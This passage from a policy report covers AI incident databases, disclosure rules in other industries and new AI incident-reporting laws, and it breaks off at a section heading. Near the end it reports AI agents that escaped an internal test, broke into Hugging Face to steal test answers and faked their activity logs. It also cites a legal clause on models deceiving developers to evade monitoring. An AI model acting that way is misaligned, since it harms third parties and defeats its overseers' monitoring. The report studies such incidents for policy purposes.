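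### Who brings incidents to light

*Who Is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) is one of the few studies of who first makes an incident public. It covers 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC repository. Victims, witnesses and other members of the public revealed more of them than any other group, while developers and organisations that used AI reported few. But when a government body had used the system, journalists, regulators and researchers were the main source.

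This difference makes sense if victims mostly report what they can recognise. In one of the incidents, a shop's face recognition system mistook a woman for a banned shoplifter, and staff told her to leave even after she showed three forms of photo identification. She knew about the mistake at once, whereas a claimant with a hidden fraud score depends on somebody who can examine the system to find one.

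Since 2023, editors of the AI Incident Database have tried to get more information from companies by tagging public responses from developers and operators. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents. Richards and colleagues found that only five of these reports were official statements that a company had volunteered. Many of the rest recorded what victims, parents or legislators had said, and others quoted a company answering a journalist or regulator. One of the five official statements was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its launch. Another came from the operator of a security robot that had hit a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from what had happened but did not explain what they would do differently.

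Companies' securities filings disclose almost as little, covering fewer than 2% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to the companies. But a public database will always understate how many faults companies detect, because a fault that a company finds and fixes in private never becomes an entry. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people reported 38.3% of technical incidents, and automatic monitoring presumably caught most of the rest. Companies can therefore have extensive records of failures that outsiders never see, although many of those failures may have hurt nobody.

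### What follows a recorded harm

A harm appears in a database only after it has passed all the filters on the way to becoming public. In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined what followed 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository. They used a language model to classify the responses and checked a sample by hand.

| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51% |
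| Investigation | 34% |
| Legal action begun | 17% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 11% |
| Fine, criminal charge or other penalty | 11% |
| Public outcry | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 7% |
| Compensation | 6% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 4% |

Xiao and colleagues group these responses, along with removals and recalls, by purpose. Acknowledgement occurred in 54% of incidents, attribution of responsibility in 47%, some remedy in 25% and reform in 20%. A company statement counts as acknowledgement even if it denies wrongdoing. Regulators and other government bodies were involved in most investigations and in 101 of the 114 incidents with penalties. Affected people mostly appeared as protesters or plaintiffs.

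The most striking figure for oversight feedback is the 9% for public outcry. These harms were public, and most had been in the news, but few seem to have caused much anger. Some protests may have gone unreported, and the data stop in December 2024, so later responses are missing. For example, the study includes Garcia's lawsuit but not her settlement or California's chatbot law, both of which came later. The share of incidents that eventually lead to reform is therefore probably above 20%. However, the data also leave out incidents that never became public, which probably led to reform less often.

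An incident can draw a response even when the culprit is unknown. In 29% of the incidents with tagged responses that Richards and colleagues studied, nobody knew who had built or used the system, compared with 9.4% of all incidents. Most of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. At a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, fake nude images of girls led parents to organise, the police to investigate and campaigners to call for new laws, even though the police had recovered no images. Editors only began tagging responses in 2023, so the tagged incidents may over-represent newer problems such as deepfakes. The Westfield case suggests that a clear victim and an organised group of parents can matter more than an identified developer.

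### Slow harm to children

For *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD's monitor. The most common specific harm to an individual child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, followed by sexual exploitation, with 131. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. They also had a category for desensitisation, in which a child gradually stops reacting to disturbing material, but no incidents fell into it.

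Jiao and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of how often children suffer each harm. A fake nude image gives a school, a police force or a newspaper something specific to respond to. Dependence on a chatbot develops in private over months and may never produce an event that anyone reports. The 79 incidents show that slow harm can enter the databases, perhaps after a lawsuit or an investigation has documented it, but not how many other children have the same problem.

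Surveys come closer to measuring what incident databases miss. In a Common Sense Media survey in spring 2025, 12% of American teenagers said they used AI companions for emotional support. This figure measures exposure rather than harm, since some of them may have benefited, but the group is far too large for newspapers to cover one child at a time.

### One incident or thousands?

AI incident databases have no agreed way to count incidents when one faulty model harms thousands of people. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem in the field, along with how to decide when an incident begins and ends and whether a repeated failure is a new incident.

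The AI Incident Database has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefits affair, which had thousands of victims, and at least 41 entries about Tesla crashes. Because the database records the whole affair as one entry, counting entries makes diffuse harm look smaller, even after it has become widely known.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) describes harms that are hard for editors to record as incidents. Nobody outside the Dutch tax office could say exactly when its faulty algorithm came into use, and the harm has no obvious end because some families lost their children to foster care. Editors could treat each family as a separate incident, but only if they knew about each one. Other harms have no individual cases to count. YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more videos alleging election fraud to people who already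 doubted the result. The damage may be to public debate as a whole, and it is unclear whether any particular viewer was a victim.

Editors partly solve this problem by linking "variants", incidents that have the same causes, involve the same system and do similar harm. They could then group a thousand wrong benefit decisions under one fault and still count each one in the total. This works well only if editors know the technical cause, which news reports often leave out. Two Tesla crashes, for example, may look alike in the newspaper but result from different faults.

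Other researchers count differently. Allmendinger and colleagues count each harmful event or continuing episode, along with any later lawsuits and investigations, only once. Mengesha and colleagues give each entry an estimated number of harms. Under that rule, the 12 self-harm entries for 2025 represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two entries that describe a general problem. The two entries for 2024 represent two harms. A change in how journalists write about self-harm can therefore multiply the count by thousands.

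The best way to count incidents depends on the purpose. An engineer needs the number of distinct faults, because one repair may resolve every case caused by the same fault, while a compensation scheme needs the number of victims. A regulator comparing two years needs the number of harmful events and how often the systems were used. A database could serve all three by recording each fault once, with separate fields for the number of people harmed, harmful events and uses, each marked as known, estimated or unknown.

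### Harms that need surveys or company data

Incident reports are most useful for rare, severe events that investigators can examine one by one, such as fatal crashes. Mengesha and colleagues argue that surveys or data from providers are needed when harms are very common, or too diffuse or private for people to report. The choice of method depends largely on whether the victims know what happened to them.

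| Harm | Suitable source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Surveys of random samples of the public | Some victims do not know the images exist |
| Emotional dependence on chatbots | Repeated surveys that include non-users | A link with chatbot use does not prove that the chatbot caused the problem |
| Bad replies to people at risk of suicide | Providers' records of conversations | The provider decides what counts as a bad reply and what to publish |
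| Wrong benefit, debt or credit decisions | Operators' records, with checks on a random sample | Checkers need independent evidence of the right decision |

Claimants who have never heard of their fraud score can't report it in a survey, so outsiders need access to the operator's records. For private conversations, the provider may be the only one with enough data, but its figures are hard to use if nobody else can examine how it produced them. Mental health conversations are so sensitive that publishing the records would create a new harm. Outside researchers would instead need either secure access or totals that an auditor had checked.

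Deliberate attacks are even harder to measure, because criminals do not report how many people they tried to deceive, and failed attempts often leave no record. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in cyberattacks or deepfake scams. They could reach a result for voice-cloning fraud only by using a rough measure of who might be exposed, because nobody knew how many people the fraudsters had called.

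## What reporting and disclosure rules achieved in other industries

Operators' records contain many failures that never reach the news. Lawmakers have tried to get access to such records in other industries for two purposes. Confidential reports help an industry learn from its mistakes, and public disclosure lets customers, workers, investors or voters press for change.

The two purposes often call for opposite rules. A pilot is more likely to admit a mistake if nobody will learn her name, but customers can't avoid a dangerous firm unless they know which one it is. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and concluded that few systems serve both purposes. If a regulator asks for voluntary reports and also issues fines, the people with the most incidents to report have the most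 reason to withhold them.

### Why aviation protects people who report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

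The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works as follows:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of something unsafe. The form includes a strip with the person's name and contact details.
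2. Analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. If they find a continuing hazard, such as a confusing chart, they alert whoever can fix it.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it. It removes identifying details from the report and can then add the text to a public database.
4. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the strip proves that the pilot reported it. The FAA can still record a violation but will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as the report arrived within 10 days, the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has no other recent violation.

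The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which other agencies investigate openly. It matters most for near misses that leave no trace. A pilot who drifts off her assigned altitude at night may be the only person who knows, and she gains nothing by reporting it unless the report protects her if the error is discovered later. In exchange, the public does not learn which airline was involved. The number of reports, like other raw counts, can't be used as an accident rate.

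The FAA now runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Wei and Heim also cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. But these collisions aren't embarrassing for pilots to report, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often people report their own errors.

A similar system could let a caseworker report strange fraud scores without risking her job. That would help with attribution, but someone would still have to act on the report. Airlines have a strong reason to act on reports because a crash would be public and very expensive. In the Robodebt and Horizon cases, officials or suppliers had clear warnings and carried on, so additional confidential reports might have changed little.

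### Why most medical harm goes unreported

Hospitals adopted incident reporting too, with much weaker results. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' incident reports with cases of harm from care that doctors had found in the medical records of a sample of older patients. The reports covered only about 14% of those cases. In most of the other cases, staff had not thought there was anything to report. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of side effects from medicines and found that a median of 94% went unreported.

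Protection from blame can't solve this problem on its own. A nurse who thinks an infection after surgery was bad luck sees no mistake to report, just as a caseworker who believes a fraud score doesn't see the person it flagged as a victim. The doctors found the harm because they started from a sample of patients instead of waiting for reports.

Making reports compulsory doesn't guarantee that employers will file them. American nursing homes must send the government a summary of injuries to their workers, but only 40% do, according to The American Prospect. George Washington University's *Unionized Nursing Homes 78% More Likely to Report Workplace Injury and Illness* reports that, two years after their workers unionised, homes were 31 percentage points more likely than non-union homes to send the summary. The study concerns harm to staff, not patients, but it shows that many employers ignore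 even a simple reporting duty when nobody presses them to comply.

### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The strongest evidence that publicity can reduce harm comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces. In May 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the others. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used these thresholds as a natural experiment. A firm fined $41,000 was probably no more dangerous than one fined $39,000, but it was much more likely to appear in the local newspaper. OSHA had not announced the thresholds, so employers could not try to stay just below them.

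Johnson then looked at what inspectors found over the next three years at *other* workplaces in the same industry, within 5 km of the fined firm. A 2017 draft, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), gives the steps of the calculation:

- Crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points, because regional offices did not follow the rule strictly.
- Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near firms just above the threshold than near firms just below it.
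- If the press releases caused the whole difference, each one reduced violations by 0.45 ÷ 0.26, or about 1.7 per inspection.
- Workplaces near the firms below the threshold averaged 2.36 violations, so the reduction was about 73%.

Johnson repeated the test at penalty amounts that triggered no press release and found no effect. For the period before 2009, he found an effect at $40,000 only in the two regions that already used that threshold. Accidents that killed a worker or put at least three in hospital were also 47% less common near firms above the threshold, but such accidents are rare and this estimate is much less certain.

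The published paper equates one press release with 210 inspections, while the draft, which counted only workplaces within 5 km, put the figure at 40 or more. Slides for a later talk, Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2022), show improvements up to 50 km away. The equivalent number of inspections therefore depends heavily on the size of the area counted, and the 73% figure is easier to interpret.

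Managers may have improved safety because they expected more inspections or feared how their own workers would react. They improved at least as much on faults the press release did not name, which suggests they were not only guessing what inspectors would look for next. *Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found no improvement at workplaces in areas with weak unions. Johnson compared areas rather than unionised and non-unionised firms, and areas with strong unions differ in other ways. Still, the result fits the finding by Weil and colleagues that union members complain far more often.

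OSHA's press releases had these effects without national outrage. When OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, *The Gainesville Times* ran the story. The readers who mattered most were probably managers and workers at similar plants nearby. Unlike war deaths, which put pressure on the leaders responsible for them, the press releases also changed the behaviour of employers that OSHA had not accused of anything.

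Critics of the policy object mainly to that power. A Cato Institute article criticises David Michaels, then head of OSHA, who called himself "a big fan of shaming" and said the agency would name people it could not prosecute. OSHA announced penalties before employers had contested them, and a newspaper that reports a fine may not report a successful appeal.

### Mine records that were already public

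Unlike OSHA's press releases, which contained new information, a rule on American mines put information that was already public where investors would see it. *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), a rule from the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires mining companies that file reports with the SEC to include their safety violations and deaths. They must also make a separate filing when they receive certain serious orders. The mine safety regulator already published these records on its website.

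Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) compared mines whose owners had to follow the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule with mines whose owners did not. The rule reduced safety citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*. Woody notes in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that citations were measured per hour of inspection, so a change in the number of inspections cannot easily explain the drop. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that the safety improvements were real and made the mines less productive.

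Investors seem to have reacted more strongly to an "imminent danger" order when it appeared in a company's financial filing as well as on the regulator's website. The company's share price typically fell by 1.4 percentage points more than when the order appeared only on the website, and mutual funds reduced their holdings by more than twice as much. Awuah-Offei (2020), in *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, found no significant price response, but studied only one company's regular reports, not its urgent ones.

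Mines report their own injuries, so worried owners could have underreported them. But citations, which inspectors issue, fell as well. The rule came in response to an April 2010 explosion that killed 29 miners at Upper Big Branch, a West Virginia mine owned by a publicly traded company. A bigger concern is that this disaster may have pushed other publicly traded companies to improve safety faster than private ones, even without the rule.

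If the result holds, a fact can be public for years and have little effect until it reaches people who can act on it. Some regulators object to using financial reports to influence how companies behave. When the SEC proposed dropping its climate disclosure rules (SEC, 2026), chairman Paul Atkins said disclosure duties should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior". By that standard, fewer injuries would not justify the mine rule. A law firm's list of possible changes, published on Mondaq, includes moving mine safety data from quarterly reports to a separate filing. This could weaken the rule if fewer investors read the separate filing.

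### Restaurant grades and the missing health benefit

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade card in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, that restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

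The illness result mattered most because inspectors might grade more leniently once grades affect a restaurant's income. The share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, which could mean cleaner kitchens, more lenient inspectors or both. Nearly 30 places around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified.

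Ho and colleagues believed the result too, until they tried to design a trial of grading in Seattle. They then extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found two problems:

- **An outbreak.** The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had peaked in the south of the state in 1994. Illness there was already falling when grading began, so Los Angeles was bound to improve faster than northern California. The original method found the same "effect" in southern counties that had not changed their grading rules.
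- **A missing term in the model.** Jin and Leslie had also compared foodborne illness with other digestive illness. Their model assumed that the two followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, but foodborne illness was falling while the other kind was rising. With the rest of southern California as the comparison, the original model shows a fall of about 24%. After correction it shows a rise of about 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

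Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness still fell compared with central and northern California, and that grading in Los Angeles might have improved hygiene across the south. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, consider such a region-wide effect implausible. The south covers more than 55,000 square miles, and its illness rates fell together from 1994, four years before the first grade card. The main source of the outbreak appears to have been a single egg ranch, and stricter rules for egg producers followed. The outbreak and the egg rules explain the decline much better than grading does, so the 20% figure should not be used as evidence for disclosure. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine grading's effects on inspection scores and revenue.

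Some newer support comes from New York City, where salmonella infections fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after the city introduced restaurant letter grades (Food Safety News, *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City*, 2018). But this again compares one city with its surroundings, and a regional outbreak could mislead researchers as it did in California.

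### Surgeons who avoided the sickest patients

In December 1990 New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients, and later added figures for each surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of frailty that databases don't record.

An invented example shows why a surgeon whose death rate is published might refuse sicker patients. She operates on 80 patients with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk, so on average 2.8 of the 100 die. If she refuses the 20 sicker patients, her death rate falls from 2.8% to 1%. But if a quarter of those 20 die without surgery, they account for five deaths instead of two, and total deaths rise to 5.8. Partly adjusting her published rate for patients' risk would reduce the benefit she gets from refusing them, and full adjustment would remove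 it.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) therefore studied elderly heart attack patients, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The study compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. Report cards led to more of the sickest patients being treated at teaching hospitals, which may treat them better. But surgeons also shifted operations towards healthier patients, and sicker patients had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002).

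Doctors described the same behaviour in a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite. In it, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier patients because of the report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. Other studies found that deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply, but most looked only at patients who had the operation. Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, so they may have missed improvements that took hospitals longer to make.

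### Does mandated disclosure usually fail?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider call mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argue that it works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies present them clearly, and people read them, understand them and use them to make a better decision. Each new notice also competes with the others for attention. Most people therefore ignore loan terms and privacy policies, and more disclosure can make the problem worse.

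Restaurant grades were a favourite counterexample to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism of disclosure because anyone can understand a letter in a window. That example is much weaker without the 20% fall in illness. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticise disclosure meant to help individuals make choices. Mine safety filings can work if a few fund managers read them, and OSHA's press releases can work if nearby employers fear that their workers will read the releases.

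A letter telling a benefit claimant that software scored his claim is closer to the notices they criticise. He may not read it, and he can't choose another benefits office. The letter could still be useful months later if a charity or lawyer asks why his payments stopped.

The disclosure rules that changed behaviour had four things in common: a measure that people could compare, a named party, an audience that could penalise that party, and someone who checked the facts.

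| Rule | Measure | Party named | Audience able to impose a cost | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA press releases | Penalties | Employer | Workers and unions | OSHA inspectors | Fewer violations nearby |
| Mine safety filings | Violations and deaths | Mining company | Investors | Mine inspectors | Fewer citations and injuries |
| Restaurant grades | Letter grade | Restaurant | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores, no proven health benefit |
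| Surgery report cards | Adjusted death rate | Hospital and surgeon | Patients, doctors and insurers | State agencies | Worse outcomes for sicker patients |

Surgery report cards met all four conditions and still did harm, so the conditions are not enough. The measure must also be hard to improve by turning people away. Because these rules share so many features, comparing them cannot show which condition matters most.

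### Would the conditions hold for harmful software?

Complaints would be a poor measure of a benefits system, because an office could reduce them by not mentioning the software in its letters. The share of wrong decisions in a random sample would be better, but an office judged on it might discourage claims from people with irregular wages, whose cases are the hardest to score. Auditors could guard against this as Dranove and colleagues did, by following everyone who might have been entitled to help, including people who gave up.

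A restaurant's failings can be reported under one name, but a wrong fraud score may involve a software vendor, an office that set the threshold and a caseworker who approved the result. In the Horizon affair, local papers named the accused postmasters. OSHA's press releases had no effect on firms in other industries, probably because managers there did not think the news concerned them. Reports that named the product and its fault, as well as the office, would warn other offices using the same software that they could have the same problem.

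**An audience that can impose consequences.** This is the hardest condition to meet for public systems. Claimants can't go elsewhere and a benefits office has no share price, so the pressure would have to come from unions, charities, courts and legislators. The congressional hearings on improper payments that Ban and Hill studied are a partial model. But overpayments cost the government money, which gives legislators a reason to care that they may not have when a claimant receives too little. Private systems are easier to influence, because companies that buy hiring or credit software can switch to another vendor.

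In the workplace, mine and restaurant cases, inspectors were already visiting before the publicity began. Few automated decision systems have equivalent inspectors. Researchers can test some commercial products, such as face analysis software, from outside, but they can't send invented claims to a benefits office. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments combine company disclosures with independent checks, an approach it calls "trust but verify". Such checks need not cover every office. OSHA and its state counterparts inspected under 1% of workplaces in 2016, and publicity increased the effect of those inspections. But inspectors of automated decisions would first need a legal right to see the files.

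## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

A reporting law relies on companies to report harm themselves, so it only works for harm that a company knows about and that the law counts as an incident. Inspectors, by contrast, can look for harm whether or not anyone has complained. The European Union, California and New York have passed reporting laws for AI. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required crash reports from the makers of driving software since 2021.

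| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for some large-scale harms | No reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No reports |
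| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 |
| US crash reporting order | Named manufacturers and operators | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for others | An entry for each report, with some redactions |

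Under the EU law, a provider is roughly whoever develops a system or model and puts it on the market. A frontier developer is a company that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, a threshold that only the largest models reach.

### Which European duties apply now

Article 55 covers general-purpose models that are capable or widespread enough to pose a risk to the EU as a whole. According to Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, their providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them along with possible fixes. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission issued a form for the reports that November (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's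 *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 73 matters more for automated decision systems, because the Act's high-risk list includes software used in hiring, policing and access to essential services. But it has almost nothing to apply to yet, because in July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments do not postpone Article 73 itself, but a provider can hardly owe a report about a high-risk system until the classification rules apply.

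Systems on the market before December 2027 may have even longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the rules will apply to them only if somebody substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a benefits office began scoring claims today and left the software unchanged, more than three and a half years might pass before anyone had to report its errors.

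The system for receiving reports is also incomplete. By late July 2026, several member states had not appointed the authorities they needed, and the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was due in August 2025.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in the European Commission's draft guidance (2025), covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A breach of rights need not injure anyone or happen on a particular day, so diffuse harm can qualify.

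However, the provider has to determine whether its system caused the incident. It usually has the best evidence of what its software did, but it also has the strongest incentive to doubt that the software was to blame. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report once it has established that its system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, and at most 15 days after it or the system's user becomes aware of the incident. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

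### California and New York: only the gravest incidents

California's law applies to what it calls critical safety incidents. The California Legislature's *SB 53* defines four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
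- theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only the last of these can be a near miss, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

Members of the public can also send in reports. The state must review companies' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Officials may pass companies' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through a records request. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first anonymised summary as due on 1 January 2027 and, as of August 2026, showed none filed.

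New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the act adopted some of California's main definitions but kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. New York's officials will therefore hear of an incident up to 12 days sooner than California's. The passages quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* include the same deception clause as California's law. IRMI notes that the reports are also exempt from New York's public records law and that the first summary is not due until January 2028. New York residents will wait a year longer for a summary than Californians.

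### Crash reports that anyone can download

The crash order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person watches the road. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a report if a crash did certain kinds of harm and the software was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The company does not have to decide whether the software was at fault, so the rule avoids the attribution problem that weakens Article 73. The company must also report a crash that it has only read about in a newspaper or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

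Each month the agency publishes files that give the company, the vehicle model, the month of the crash and a description. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the software version, the description, and whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, which are the details most likely to explain a crash.

The files also lack the data needed to calculate crash rates. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* states that companies do not have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. A manufacturer whose cars automatically send it data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to call, even if its cars are safer.

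In 2025 the agency loosened the rules. It extended the deadline for reporting the worst crashes from one day to five (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also added a $1,000 damage threshold for many minor crashes, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and dropped routine updates with no new information. These changes probably deprived investigators of little useful information, since they mostly removed duplicate reports and reports of minor damage. But they make it harder to compare years, because a fall in reports after June 2025 could come from the new rules instead of safer cars.

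### Four harms under these rules

The table applies the definitions to four invented harms. It assumes that the EU's postponed rules are in force.

| Harm | EU | California and New York | US crash order | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi kills a pedestrian | No report under Article 73 | No report | Report within 5 days | An entry naming the company and model |
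| A chatbot user dies by suicide | Possible report under Article 55 | Almost certainly no report | No report | Nothing |
| A biased benefit score affects 20,000 people | Report under Article 73, if the provider accepts that it broke rights rules | No report | No report | Nothing |
| A model evades monitoring in a laboratory and staff stop it | Probably no report | Report only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No report | At most, part of an anonymised summary |

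The public could read only the report on the crash, which would probably be in the news anyway. The EU's AI Act largely leaves road vehicles to separate safety laws, so Article 73 would not require a report on the crash.

The suicide is harder to classify. The EU's definition includes deaths to which an AI system contributes indirectly, but Article 55 applies to the company that provides the model. The developer of a companion app that uses another company's model would have no duty under that article, and the model's provider might never hear of the death. Even a company that knows of a death may dispute the connection, as OpenAI did after Adam Raine died. In California, such a death is more likely to be reported through the incident reporting mechanism in Adam's Law than under SB 53, at least when the victim is a child.

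The draft European guidance treats discriminatory loan approvals, a close parallel to the benefit score, as reportable, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. But a score that misreads irregular wages may be wrong without being discriminatory, and the provider could then conclude that the error broke no rule protecting rights. A large number of victims would not by itself trigger the two-day deadline for a "widespread infringement", because that term covers harm across several member states. The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered systems like Robodebt and MiDAS.

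If the national authority did receive a report, it would have to inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. An equality regulator might then take up the case, much as a union or law firm did in the benefit scandals. Article 73 does not require anyone to tell the claimants.

The American frontier laws would not cover this case. To reach the laws' $1 billion loss threshold, 20,000 claimants would each have to lose $50,000, and the loss would have to come from a single incident involving a frontier model. Robodebt would not have qualified, whatever its total losses, because it was not a single incident and did not involve a frontier model.

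### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, had escaped an internal test and reached the open internet. They had then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Mission Local reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had given them.

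A California emergency services official told a legislative hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report. His office later said that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. No deaths or injuries were known, so the deception clause was the only one likely to apply. There was a reasonable case for applying it, because the agents had faked parts of their activity logs and the test was designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception. The decision probably depended on whether the breach showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", for which the law sets no measurable standard. New York's law uses the same phrase, so its 72-hour deadline might have made no difference.

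OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. But EU rules did not require an independent investigation or require OpenAI to share the lessons with other developers.

The public learned of the breach from OpenAI's statement and from METR and Redwood Research, two outside research groups to which the company gave access. The groups published a detailed account of what the agents did. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or its response. Readers could therefore learn much more about the agents' behaviour than about what managers knew and when.

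This publicity led California's attorney general to announce an investigation, members of Congress to demand records, and OpenAI's leaders to call for a stronger SB 53. The public also learned of incidents at Anthropic and Meta. Voluntary disclosure was still incomplete. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which had not been public before.

The case was also unusually easy to detect, because the victim was a technology company that could examine its own servers.

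### Should incident reports be secret?

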